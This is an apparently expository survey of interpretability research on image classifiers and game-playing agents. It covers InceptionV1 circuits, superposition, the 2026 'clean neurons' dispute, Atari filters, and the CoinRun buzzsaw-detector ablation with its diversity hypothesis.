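If a first-layer unit has weights 2 and −1 on two pixels, its gradient is (2, −1) whenever the unit is on, so each step brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, and the picture comes to resemble the filter. For a deeper unit, the gradient depends on the current picture, so different starting noise can lead to different results.

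Without constraints, optimising an image to excite a unit often produces static that does so but contains nothing recognisable. Researchers therefore shift the image by a few pixels at each step or penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. These constraints make the result easier to recognise, but they also partly determine what it looks like.

OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases*, from 2019, extended feature visualisation from single units to combinations of active units. An atlas suggested that one classifier partly relied on noodles to tell woks from frying pans. The researchers tested this prediction by adding noodles to the corner of the picture, which fooled the classifier 45 per cent of the time.

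### One chain traced through the weights

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits*, tried to explain how the features arise. They studied InceptionV1, a 22-layer classifier that Google researchers published in 2014, and looked for circuits, which are groups of units and the weights that connect them.

In one chain of features, first-layer filters respond to edges at particular angles, and the next layers combine those edges into lines and short curves. The fifth layer, by the researchers' count, has units for longer curves, each tuned to one orientation. The weights show that short curves excite such a unit if they lie along the arc it detects and inhibit it if they bend the opposite way.

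Further up, the network has units for wheels, car windows and car bodies. A car detector in the following layer has positive weights for windows in the upper part of its field of view and for wheels in the lower part. Researchers have examined the steps from curves to wheels in less detail than the steps before and after them.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested their account of the curve detectors' algorithm by using it to set the weights by hand, without any training. The resulting artificial units responded to curves much as the learned ones do. This is the strongest grade of evidence, because the account was good enough to rebuild the computation.

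The curve circuits contain about 50,000 weights, roughly 1 per cent of the network. The team also sorted the 1,000 or so units of the first five layers into families, such as edges, curves and textures, but mostly by what the units respond to. The later layers were much harder to describe.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

One reason was that many units in later layers seemed to be polysemantic. The most famous responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

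*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) starts from an ideal classifier in which each unit responds to one thing, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. Some real units come close to this, and superposition would explain why others don't. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units by representing each feature as a direction in activation space, with the directions overlapping slightly.

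For example, two units (whose activations can be negative) can hold five features if their directions are spread evenly around a circle. A later unit reads a feature by taking the dot product of the two activations with that feature's direction:

| Feature | Direction | Read-out when only feature 1 is present | Read-out when features 2 and 5 are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.62 |
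| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 3 | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | 0.19 |

If the later units ignore read-outs up to 0.31, they detect feature 1 correctly when it occurs alone. But when features 2 and 5 occur together, only feature 1, which is absent, has a read-out above 0.31. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an everyday example of this error, in which a network that activates "dog" and "heart" together may treat the result as "apple". The arrangement works only if such features rarely occur together.

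A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a layer has two units and only two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both units respond to both features because the features aren't aligned with the units, but the directions are perpendicular, so a later unit can read each feature without error. Features may not even lie along straight lines. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* cites evidence that image models arrange colours on smooth surfaces by hue, saturation and lightness.

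Sparse autoencoders provided evidence that InceptionV1 has features beyond its individual units. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Gorton applied them to the early layers and found additional curve detectors at orientations that the known units did not cover. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic units into parts that were easier to describe. Readability alone is weak evidence, because sparse autoencoders can produce readable features even from random networks. The new curve detectors are more convincing because they fill gaps in a family that researchers already understood.

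### The 2026 dispute over "clean" neurons

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata rejected much of the account he had helped to write. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. He now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks.

His main example is the cat-and-car neuron, which he now describes as a detector of V shapes. The label "cats and cars" would not have predicted how it responds to other images. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, and that rounded shapes lower its activation. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

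Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that *Zoom In* had presented as superposition. The circuit's car detector appeared to spread into a set of dog detectors in the next layer, and the researchers assumed that later units would recover the car from the combination. Cammarata now reports that no later unit uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

He blames the messy last layer of InceptionV1 on its architecture and on poor tools. He and his colleagues could at first interpret almost none of that layer's neurons. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of them easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser units, such as one for all cars where a larger network has several for different kinds, but these units did not mix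 unrelated things.

He argues that most of the remaining mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a unit's meaning extends to related patterns during training. A language-model neuron that first detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have found everything, including what it does in combination with other neurons.

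The objection about definitions is hard to dismiss, because a vague enough description can fit almost any list of inputs. A description should therefore also predict which new inputs will leave the unit inactive, as the V-shape account seems to do for the dobermann. Even a description that passes every test may be incomplete, because the unit can still respond unexpectedly to an input nobody tried.

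Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. This estimate isn't directly comparable with his team's much-quoted 2023 figure of 1.7 per cent, which used a different model, older tools and a different measure. The closest comparison is on that older model, GPT-2 XL, in which he now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of 500 sampled neurons, according to Hindustan Times.

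In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper co-authored by Cammarata, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used measurements on one language model instead of judging by eye. Descriptions written by AI agents could be used to predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is fairly lenient. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and put back activations simulated from its description, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

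They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the model's expert layers increased its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models with the same error limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number it had to keep rose about twentyfold. A larger model may therefore have tidier neurons and still need an explanation with many more parts.

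This evidence comes from image classifiers and language models, so it isn't enough to determine how readable a policy network's units are. But if Cammarata is right about architecture, a messy unit in an old Atari network might reflect poor training more than a shortage of units. Someone could test this by training agents of the same size with old and new architectures and comparing how well descriptions of their units predict the units' responses to new screens.

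*The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Cammarata's suggestion to ask "what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out" instead of which object it represents. This approach also suits agents well. A unit in a policy network might respond to both ghosts and dead ends, for example, because both call for turning back. Such a unit would look polysemantic to someone sorting its inputs by object, even though its effect on the action is coherent.

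### Filters and neurons in Atari agents

The broadest early comparison of agents' features is *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). It covers seven training methods on 55 games, with nearly the same network throughout. Five methods adjust the weights by gradients: A2C, IMPALA, DQN and two of DQN's descendants, Rainbow and Ape-X. The other two are evolutionary methods, which make random changes to the weights and favour the versions that score well.

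Classifiers trained on photographs nearly always develop crisp edge detectors in the first layer. The gradient-trained agents sometimes had similar filters, but these were never as crisp. In Venture, a game that DQN and A2C often failed to learn, these two agents' filters looked more random, which suggests that the structure in other games came from successful learning.

The gradient-trained agents' filters also had larger weights on the newest of the four frames than on the older three, a pattern absent in the evolutionary agents. The evolutionary agents' filters were less regular even when their scores were competitive, so an agent can apparently play well without neat edge detectors.

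To identify what a channel responds to, the researchers found the patches of real game screens that activated it most. They also used feature visualisation. Most of their clearest examples come from Seaquest, the submarine game:

| Layer | Agent | Apparent feature | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | Rainbow | One fixed place on the screen | Screen patches |
| Convolutional 1 | Rainbow | Blinking objects, including the oxygen gauge when it is low | Screen patches |
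| Convolutional 3 | Ape-X | The submarine | Activations during play, screen patches |
| Convolutional 3 | Rainbow | The submarine blinking as its oxygen runs out | Artificial input, screen patches |
| Output | Rainbow | The submarine's position and the seabed | Artificial input |

The progression from edges in the first layer to a submarine in the third resembles a short version of the classifier hierarchy, but the second row fits it poorly. A first-layer filter can detect blinking just by comparing successive frames, yet in this game blinking directly signals low oxygen. So even a first-layer feature that is simple to compute can be closely tied to the task.

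None of these examples included a causal intervention, such as switching off the submarine neuron to see whether the agent lost track of its submarine. That neuron passed two tests, one that observed it during play and one that examined the image patches that activated it most strongly, but both show only what activates it. The researchers also suggest that later filters use the fixed-place filter as an anchor for locating other things, but this is untested.

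Researchers found no specialised submarine neuron in the evolutionary agents, whose activations seemed more spread out. It is hard to know how much weight to give this, since they searched by eye and could have missed one.

A network can contain information that its policy does not act on, as an A2C agent playing Seaquest shows. In a t-SNE map of the agent's last hidden layer, one cluster consisted of screens on which the oxygen was running out. Yet in all three A2C runs, the agent dived to the bottom and shot fish until its oxygen was gone, without surfacing. Only the network's value head might use the distinction, or the screens might cluster simply because they look alike.

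### Artificial screens

Feature visualisation was less successful in deeper layers. In Seaquest, the artificial input generated for one of a Rainbow agent's outputs contained a recognisable submarine and seabed, but those for a DQN agent's outputs were not interpretable. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, one Rainbow unit appeared to respond to the lanes. In Pong, the third-layer images contained vertical lines and small ball-like objects, but *An Atari Model Zoo* cautions that such resemblances need further checks. Later researchers had similar trouble with an agent trained on CoinRun.

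Gradient ascent can produce images that the game could never display. Adjusting the constraints by hand helps, but the researcher may then keep adjusting them until an expected object, such as a ball, appears.

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, kept the search closer to plausible screens. They first trained a generative network to turn a short code z into a game screen d(z). Then they changed the code to increase a target T that depends on the agent's output for that screen:

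z ← z + η · ∂T(d(z))/∂z

The target might be high when the agent expects a very low reward or strongly prefers one action. In Atari games and a driving simulator, the method revealed situations that the agents handled badly.

These screens are easier to recognise than those from unrestricted gradient ascent, partly because the generator has learned what screens look like. The generator could therefore draw a ghost that doesn't affect the agent's output, so a researcher should remove the ghost and measure the output again. The method is also better suited to finding weaknesses than to testing for hierarchical features, because the target depends on the whole agent's output rather than on what each layer contributes.

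### Giving an agent a classifier's features

A more direct test is to give an agent features learned from photographs and see whether they help. Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *The Unsurprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, froze the weights of pretrained vision networks and trained only a small policy on top. The tasks included moving through indoor scenes, controlling a simulated robot hand and using a robot arm in a kitchen. Policies given the frozen features could perform comparably to policies given the true state of the environment, and sometimes did better.

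Earlier layers worked better for fine control, and later layers worked better for navigation, where recognising the scene matters more. Combining features from several layers gave the best results. We would expect these results if later layers discard exact positions. A classifier should output "cup" wherever the cup is, but a robot has to locate the cup to within a centimetre or so to pick it up.

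Later work found limits to the advantage of pretrained features. *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* (Hansen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) found that a shallow convolutional network trained from scratch was competitive with frozen pretrained features if the training images were randomly altered. *Where Are We in the Search for an Artificial Visual Cortex for Embodied Intelligence?* (Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained networks on 17 tasks and found that none was best on all of them.

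Reinforcement learning may benefit less from pretrained visual features than imitation learning does. Parisi and colleagues trained their policies to copy expert demonstrations, which give a correct action for every example, much like a classifier's labels. Schneider, Krug and colleagues studied agents that learn from reward using a learned model of their environment (*The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Pretrained features did not help these agents learn from less experience or handle unfamiliar conditions better than features learned from scratch did.

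Freezing pretrained features can also hurt performance. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) built the robot policy OpenVLA from a pretrained vision and language model, and found that they had to keep training its vision layers for the policy to perform well. They suspected that the original features lacked the fine spatial detail that a robot needs.

These experiments show that a policy can often use a classifier's features, but not that an agent trained from scratch would develop the same ones. The success of shallow networks suggests that such an agent often does not need them.

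### Why an agent's features might differ

*An Atari Model Zoo* gives the visual simplicity of Atari screens as a possible reason for the less crisp edge detectors. A photograph of a dog may show any breed from any angle, so a classifier benefits from parts it can recombine. An Atari object is small and looks almost the same each time, so a few filters matched to its shape may be enough.

Research on other networks gives some support to this explanation. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) discusses the hypothesis that networks trained on large, diverse data tend towards the same representations, while those trained on narrow data each have their own quirks. The hypothesis is disputed, but if it holds, there is much less reason to expect similar features in two agents that see only Pong than in two classifiers trained on millions of photographs.

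Having few layers also limits the features an Atari network can build. A first-layer unit receives a patch of the screen measuring 8 by 8 pixels, a second-layer unit 20 by 20, and a third-layer unit 36 by 36, or about 18 per cent of the screen. Only the fully connected layer can combine objects from opposite sides of the screen. The network has three convolutional layers, whereas the best-understood curve detectors in InceptionV1 are in its fifth. This leaves little room for a separate stage of textures or parts, although much deeper policy networks now exist.

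The training task also differs. A classifier has to name the object, and InceptionV1 averages each channel over all positions just before naming it. The Atari network has separate weights for each position in its last convolutional layer, because the right action depends on where things are. Training does not reward it for distinguishing two enemies that call for the same move, or for recognising that enemies on the left and right are the same kind of object.

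The evolutionary agents played the same games with almost the same network, yet their filters were less regular and put no extra weight on the newest frame. This suggests that the training method matters, along with the simple screens and few layers. The difference may simply be that random mutation leaves behind irregular weights that don't harm the score and that gradient descent would have smoothed out.

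Researchers could separate these explanations by training the standard Atari network to label objects on Atari screens and comparing its filters with those of an agent that plays the same game. If the filters were equally blurred, the simple screens or the small network would be the likelier cause. If the labelling network had crisper edges and clearer object detectors, the difference would come from learning by reward.

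## Object detectors in an agent trained on CoinRun

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI examined an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game that Cobbe and colleagues built to measure generalisation. They found channels that respond to coins, buzzsaws and enemies, then edited the network's weights to check that the agent relied on these channels. *An Atari Model Zoo* had not tested its submarine neuron in this way.

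### The game and the network

The obstacles in a CoinRun level are stationary buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava pits, all of which can kill the agent's character. Boxes are harmless, and the character can run past them or land on them. The agent receives one 64 by 64 pixel colour image at a time, centred on the character. Because it does not receive earlier frames, the game draws two small squares in the top left corner of the image, whose shades show the character's horizontal and vertical velocity.

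The only reward is a fixed bonus for reaching the coin. The value head therefore estimates the chance of finishing the level, reduced slightly for delay. With a discount factor of 0.999, a coin that the agent is certain to reach in 100 steps has a value of about 90 per cent of the bonus.

The researchers trained the agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps, nearly eight times as many as Cobbe and colleagues had used, and gave it an endless supply of random levels. They started from the IMPALA network and simplified it:

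| Layer | Make-up | Part of the screen that can affect one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 16 filters, 7 × 7 | 7 × 7 pixels |
| Convolutional 2 | 32 filters, 5 × 5 | 16 × 16 |
| Convolutional 3 | 32 filters, 5 × 5 | 24 × 24 |
| Convolutional 4 | 32 filters, 5 × 5 | 42 × 42 |
| Convolutional 5 | 32 filters, 5 × 5 | Up to the whole screen |
| Fully connected | 256 units, then 512 | Whole screen |
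| Output | 1 value and 9 actions | Whole screen |

A pooling step follows every convolutional layer except the second and merges each 2 by 2 block of activations into one, so the patches in the last column grow quickly.

The researchers also removed IMPALA's residual connections, so all information about the screen has to pass through every layer. Cutting the number of convolutional layers from 12 to 5 seemed to matter most. In the smaller network, the object detectors were concentrated in the third layer. With more layers, they were spread over several and mixed with features that were harder to interpret. This agent is therefore easier to read partly because the researchers simplified its architecture, and the same methods might reveal less in a standard IMPALA agent.

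### Dividing the value estimate among hidden activations

Instead of marking influential pixels, as a saliency map does, the researchers measured how much each activation in the third convolutional layer contributed to the value estimate. They treated the network as two functions in succession:

V(x) = F(A(x))

A turns the screen x into the third layer's activations, and F turns those activations into a value.

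The simplest measure of an activation's contribution is its size multiplied by its gradient. But the gradient describes only the present slope. If an activation has already had its full effect, the slope may be zero, and the activation will seem irrelevant. Integrated gradients, the method the researchers chose, averages the slope over the whole way up from zero:

attribution(x) = [ ∫₀¹ ∇F(α · A(x)) dα ] ⊙ A(x)

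The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. As α goes from 0 to 1, all the activations grow together from zero to their actual values. The researchers approximated the integral by averaging the gradient at ten points, α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.

Suppose the layer had only two activations, c for a coin and e for an enemy, and the rest of the network computed

F = 0.6 + 0.2 · min(c, 1) − 0.3 · e

On a screen where c is 2 and e is 0.5, the value is 0.65. The two methods divide it differently:

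| Activation | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| c = 2 | 0 | +0.20 |
| e = 0.5 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Sum | −0.15 | +0.05 |

The coin's current gradient is zero because raising c above 1 has no further effect. Along the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 0.2 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is therefore 0.1, and multiplying it by 2 gives the coin an integrated gradient of 0.20. The integrated gradients for both activations add up to 0.05, the difference between the value of 0.65 and the value of 0.6 when both activations are zero. For any F, the attributions sum to V(x) − F(0), apart from small errors in approximating the integral.

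Positive attributions raise the agent's estimated chance of finishing the level, and negative ones lower it. One weakness of the method, shared with other interventions on activations, is that the scaled-down activations between zero and the actual values may never occur in play. The researchers considered zero a good starting point in practice because F(0) was of the same order as the average value estimate.

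### From 32 channels to a few detectors

Integrated gradients produce a separate number for every channel at every position on every screen. To condense them, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers M by the product of two smaller ones:

M ≈ W · H

Each row of M holds the attributions of the 32 channels at one position on one screen, and the rows come from a few thousand screens. Each row of H is a direction, a recurring pattern across the 32 channels. W records how strongly each direction is present at each position. No entry in the three matrices can be negative, so patterns can only add to one another. Because attributions can be negative, the researchers split each row of attributions into its positive and negative parts. For example, (0.3, −0.2) becomes the two rows (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.2).

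The researchers used four directions and labelled the resulting features by hand as buzzsaw, coin, enemy moving left, and agent or enemy moving right. Each of these four directions lay close to a single channel of the network, so the factorisation mostly picked out the relevant channels and did little to separate tangled ones.

The researchers also factorised the activations themselves into 16 directions. Some corresponded to coins and buzzsaws, and others to walls, steps, platform ends and box corners. A channel can respond strongly to platform ends even if they hardly affect the value estimate. Factorising the attributions favours channels that both respond and affect the output.

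The researchers labeled each direction by looking at the patches of game screens that activated it most, but these patches can be misleading about what it responds to. For one direction, labeled "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform", the top patches all contained buzzsaws, though in ordinary play the direction often responds to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby.

A separate search for the strongest example at each screen position showed that the coin direction also responds to the velocity display when the character is running right at full speed. The display is always in the top left corner, and coins never appear in the left half of the screen. The fully connected layers have separate weights for each position, so they can treat the two responses differently, even though the direction would look polysemantic in a list of its inputs that left out their positions.

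### Errors that the detectors helped to explain

The researchers built an interface that overlays the attributions on a recorded game, with a colour for each feature. They used it to investigate some of the rare levels the agent failed. In one, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the character was in mid-air. The network has no memory, so the agent had no information about the buzzsaw's position while it was hidden. The character drifted too far right and hit the buzzsaw.

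The interface also helped explain sudden errors in the value estimate. In one case, the estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin detector. In another, it fell from 94 to 85 per cent when the grey-blue character crouched against a mottled background and activated the buzzsaw detector. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but the character accounted for most of the drop. These errors were too brief to affect the agent's play. Painting out the yellow-brown shape would have been a simple way to confirm the first explanation.

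Attributions were less reliable on unusual screens. At the moment of the buzzsaw error, most features had both large positive and large negative attributions, and the researchers had no good explanation for this. Even on ordinary screens, a buzzsaw sometimes had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right beside it. Their best guess was that correlated objects cause this. If coins and long walls always appear together at the end of a level, a network can raise its estimate by 2 percentage points by adding 1 for each, or by adding 3 for the coin and subtracting 1 for the wall. In the second case, the wall gets a negative attribution, though the combined effect is the same.

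### Removing the buzzsaw detector

The evidence so far concerns the value head. The policy head shares every layer with it except the last, but a shared feature might only help to predict reward. To test whether features also affect the agent's behavior, the researchers removed some from the network and counted the agent's deaths by cause. Nick Cammarata, who wrote the 2026 essay on clean neurons, developed the editing method.

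Let v be the direction of the buzzsaw detector. The researchers replaced the weights K of the next convolutional layer by

K′ = P · K, where P = I − v vᵀ / ‖v‖²

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The projection P can remove a probe's direction from activations, but here the researchers applied it to the weights, at every position of every filter. For example, if v is (0.6, 0.8) and a unit's weights on two channels are (2, 1), the new weights are (0.8, −0.6). The activation pattern (0.6, 0.8) used to add 2 to the unit's sum and now adds 0, while the unit responds to anything perpendicular to v as before. Because the real directions lay so close to single channels, the edit was nearly the same as zeroing all the weights from one channel to the next layer.

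Each agent in the table played 10,000 levels. The figures are percentages of levels lost, by cause:

| Agent and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw detector removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy detector removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

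Removing the buzzsaw detector made deaths by buzzsaw about 34 times as frequent and did not increase deaths from other causes. Removing the enemy detector did not increase buzzsaw deaths, so the two edits serve as controls for each other and show that the effect doesn't come from just any similar damage to the layer. The rise in deaths from right-moving enemies in the third row probably occurred because enemies can turn round.

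This is strong evidence that the policy uses these features. It does not show how the first three layers compute them from pixels.

The last row shows how an agent plays when it cannot see buzzsaws. By that standard, the edit removed only about 39 per cent of the agent's ability to avoid them. The researchers repeated the edit, but could not remove more than about 50 per cent without harming the agent in other ways. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

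Those other routes must also pass through the third convolutional layer, because no residual connections bypass it. The remaining information must therefore lie in other directions within that layer. Some of it may be in the channels that respond to both buzzsaws and platforms, or be spread weakly over many channels. A channel can be correctly labeled as detecting an object even if the network also represents that object elsewhere. Examining only the top four features would miss more than half of what the agent uses to avoid buzzsaws.

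### Colour patterns below and mixtures above

The third layer was much easier to interpret than the others. The lower layers seemed mostly to contain memorised colour arrangements that pick out the game's few visual patterns. The higher layers seemed to combine several objects in ways that were hard to decipher.

Unlike an image classifier, this agent has its most recognisable features in the middle layers. Detecting a buzzsaw is only a step towards deciding whether to jump, which also depends on platforms, enemies and speed. A unit that responds to a combination of these may help the agent choose an action even if the combination has no name. The patch sizes are consistent with this explanation, since a third-layer unit receives enough of the screen to cover a small object, while a fourth-layer unit receives an area three times as large that often contains several objects.

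Gradient-based feature visualisation failed beyond the first layer. The method had produced detailed pictures for InceptionV1, but for this agent it gave only featureless clouds of colour. The researchers tried shifting the image by larger and smaller amounts between steps, penalising extreme colours and changing the optimisation target. They also retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated characters and objects, and on screens with added noise. None of these changes noticeably improved the pictures.

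They believe the method failed because CoinRun requires little visual ability. A network can recognise a buzzsaw from a small arrangement of pixels that occurs nowhere else in the game. This shortcut works on game screens but responds unpredictably to other images, and gradient ascent searches all possible images. The concentration of the attributions fits this explanation. On one screen, ten combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80 per cent of the total.

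Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, found a similar problem in networks that predict CoinRun's reward from two successive screens. These networks don't choose actions, but they have to recognise when the character reaches the coin. They did this well on ordinary screens, with a squared error of about 0.05, against 0.92 for always guessing the average. The true reward is either 0 or 10, but gradient ascent produced pairs of mostly random-looking pictures with predicted rewards between 200 and 1,200. One network predicted an average reward of 40 for pairs of random noise pictures.

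Filan then edited real screens so that the character jumped up to a coin above it. The predicted reward fell from 9.7 to below 0.5, although the character still reached the coin. Probes for the distance between the character and the coin were most accurate in the third convolutional layer, where their error was still about half that of always guessing the average distance.

Filan takes these results as evidence against the idea that such networks represent the features people expect. Another possibility is that the networks did not need the distance, because on ordinary levels a network can predict the reward by recognising what the character looks like next to a coin on the ground. The researchers at OpenAI suspected that their agent used this kind of shortcut.

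### The diversity hypothesis

CoinRun randomises the layout of its levels but not the appearance of its objects or the rules of the game. The readable features were at the level of objects, which is also where the game varies. This led the researchers to propose the diversity hypothesis, which says that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction "if and only if ..." at that level.

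The "only if" half depends on an argument about generalisation. An agent trained on a few fixed levels can memorise them, so it doesn't need a general buzzsaw detector. Features that work only on those levels are likely to look arbitrary to a person. The researchers are less confident in the "if" half. Diversity can't be enough on its own, because training won't favour a detector for something that doesn't affect the reward, however much it varies. They still expect the "if" half to hold very often in practice, because they think lack of diversity is usually what limits generalisation.

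They first looked at an agent trained on 100 fixed levels and could interpret far less of it. Its value estimate rose smoothly during a level, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

To measure the effect, they trained two agents on each of seven numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000. Two researchers then independently rated eight features from each agent, without being told how many levels it had trained on. A feature scored well if it consistently focused on the same objects and if its effect on the value estimate made sense. The table gives averages over the two agents and, for the ratings, over both raters as well:

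| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Lowest to highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% | 3.8% to 52.5% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% | 6.3% to 22.5% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10.0% to 21.3% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% | 23.8% to 45.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% | 53.8% to 90.0% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 75.0% to 90.0% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% | 70.0% to 96.3% |

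All the agents completed more than 99 per cent of their own training levels. On new levels, the two agents trained on 100 levels completed 61.8 and 64.1 per cent, while those trained on 100,000 completed 99.3 and 99.4 per cent. The interpretability ratings varied much more. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one rater considered 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. Still, the lowest rating for any agent trained on 100,000 levels was higher than the highest rating for either agent trained on 100.

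When the number of training levels increased from 100 to 1,000, performance on new levels improved by 11 percentage points, while the interpretability ratings stayed low and fell slightly. Most of the increase in the ratings came between 1,000 and 10,000 levels. An agent can apparently get better at new levels for a while without its features becoming easier to interpret.

The researchers acknowledge that the ratings were subjective and noisy, and that the raters could partly guess the number of levels, for example from how smoothly the value estimate rose. The raters also stopped once the trend seemed clear to them, which introduces selection bias. The researchers describe the results as "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

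Part of the link between generalisation and readability may also come from how the researchers defined a good feature. A feature lost marks if it gave weight to background objects, because these should not matter for finishing a level. But an agent that has memorised its levels may use a background object to estimate how many steps remain. This feature would score badly even though it would be understandable once someone worked it out. The ratings therefore partly measure whether an agent plays for sensible reasons, which is closer to generalisation than to readability.

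The failed attempts at visualisation also complicate the hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, making the objects look more varied should have produced clearer low-level features, but the visualisations did not improve. The researchers suggest that they may have to judge diversity by what the task demands. If the agent can still find a buzzsaw by a simple visual trick, varying the buzzsaw's appearance may not force the network to learn anything better.

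### Later evidence

Few later studies have tested the hypothesis. None seems to have tested it directly by training agents on different numbers of levels of another game and having truly blind raters score the features.

The closest evidence comes from robot policies built on vision-language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* reports that fine-tuning on small datasets amplified memorisation, while larger datasets promoted general features. Its steering experiments showed that such features influence the robot's behaviour. The dataset finding agrees with the "only if" half, though a larger dataset differs in size as well as diversity, and a general feature isn't always easy to interpret. A training technique called knowledge insulation also promoted general features, so more data is apparently not the only way to get them.

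Other studies of CoinRun agents provide little evidence about the hypothesis. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five agents using saliency methods and reconstructions of their internal representations, but trained each on only 10 levels for 1 million steps. The OpenAI agent was trained for 2,000 times as many steps, and if the hypothesis is right, 10 levels are far too few to make clear features likely. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, proposes simulating the game inside a second neural network, so that gradients can trace how the agent's behaviour depends on earlier events. This could address cases such as the hidden buzzsaw, where the cause of the agent's death came several steps earlier.

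The name CoinRun refers to two slightly different games. The original displays velocity squares, and the version in the ProcGen suite does not. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also gives every game in the suite the same 15 actions, whereas the OpenAI agent had 9. A feature that responds partly to the velocity display, as the coin detector does, could not look quite the same in both versions.

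The most detailed comparison is in *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which describes an agent trained on Heist, another ProcGen game. In Heist, the agent collects blue, green and red keys in a fixed order, opens the matching locks and reaches a gem. The agent has the same kind of five-layer convolutional network and was trained on an unlimited supply of levels. If diverse levels and a small network were enough to produce a separate detector for each object, this agent should have them.

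Five channels in its first convolutional layer detect blue keys with over 90 per cent accuracy, five others detect red keys, and three detect the gem. A 7 by 7 filter can do this because the keys differ in colour, so these detectors may be no more sophisticated than the colour patterns in the lower layers of the CoinRun agent.

In later layers, the objects share channels. The researchers placed each key and the gem in turn at the same spot in a T-shaped maze and recorded each channel's average activation as the agent walked. The same channels were active for all four objects, but at different levels. As the agent moved, these levels rose and fell almost in parallel, with an average correlation of 0.956 in conv3a, the fourth of the five layers. Probes could still identify the current target object with over 96 per cent accuracy in the later convolutional layers tested, so these layers encode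 the target without a separate channel for each object.

Superposition doesn't explain the shared coding in any simple way. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders with four times as many features as the layers had channels, more than enough for one feature per object. The autoencoders reproduced the activations almost perfectly but kept the shared coding. When the researchers set single channels or autoencoder features to chosen values at one location, different values sent the agent towards different objects. Most of the successful values were far outside the normal range, however, so the experiment is better evidence of what the weights allow than of how the agent normally plays. Most of the results also come from one saved copy of the network, and the roles of individual channels drifted during training.

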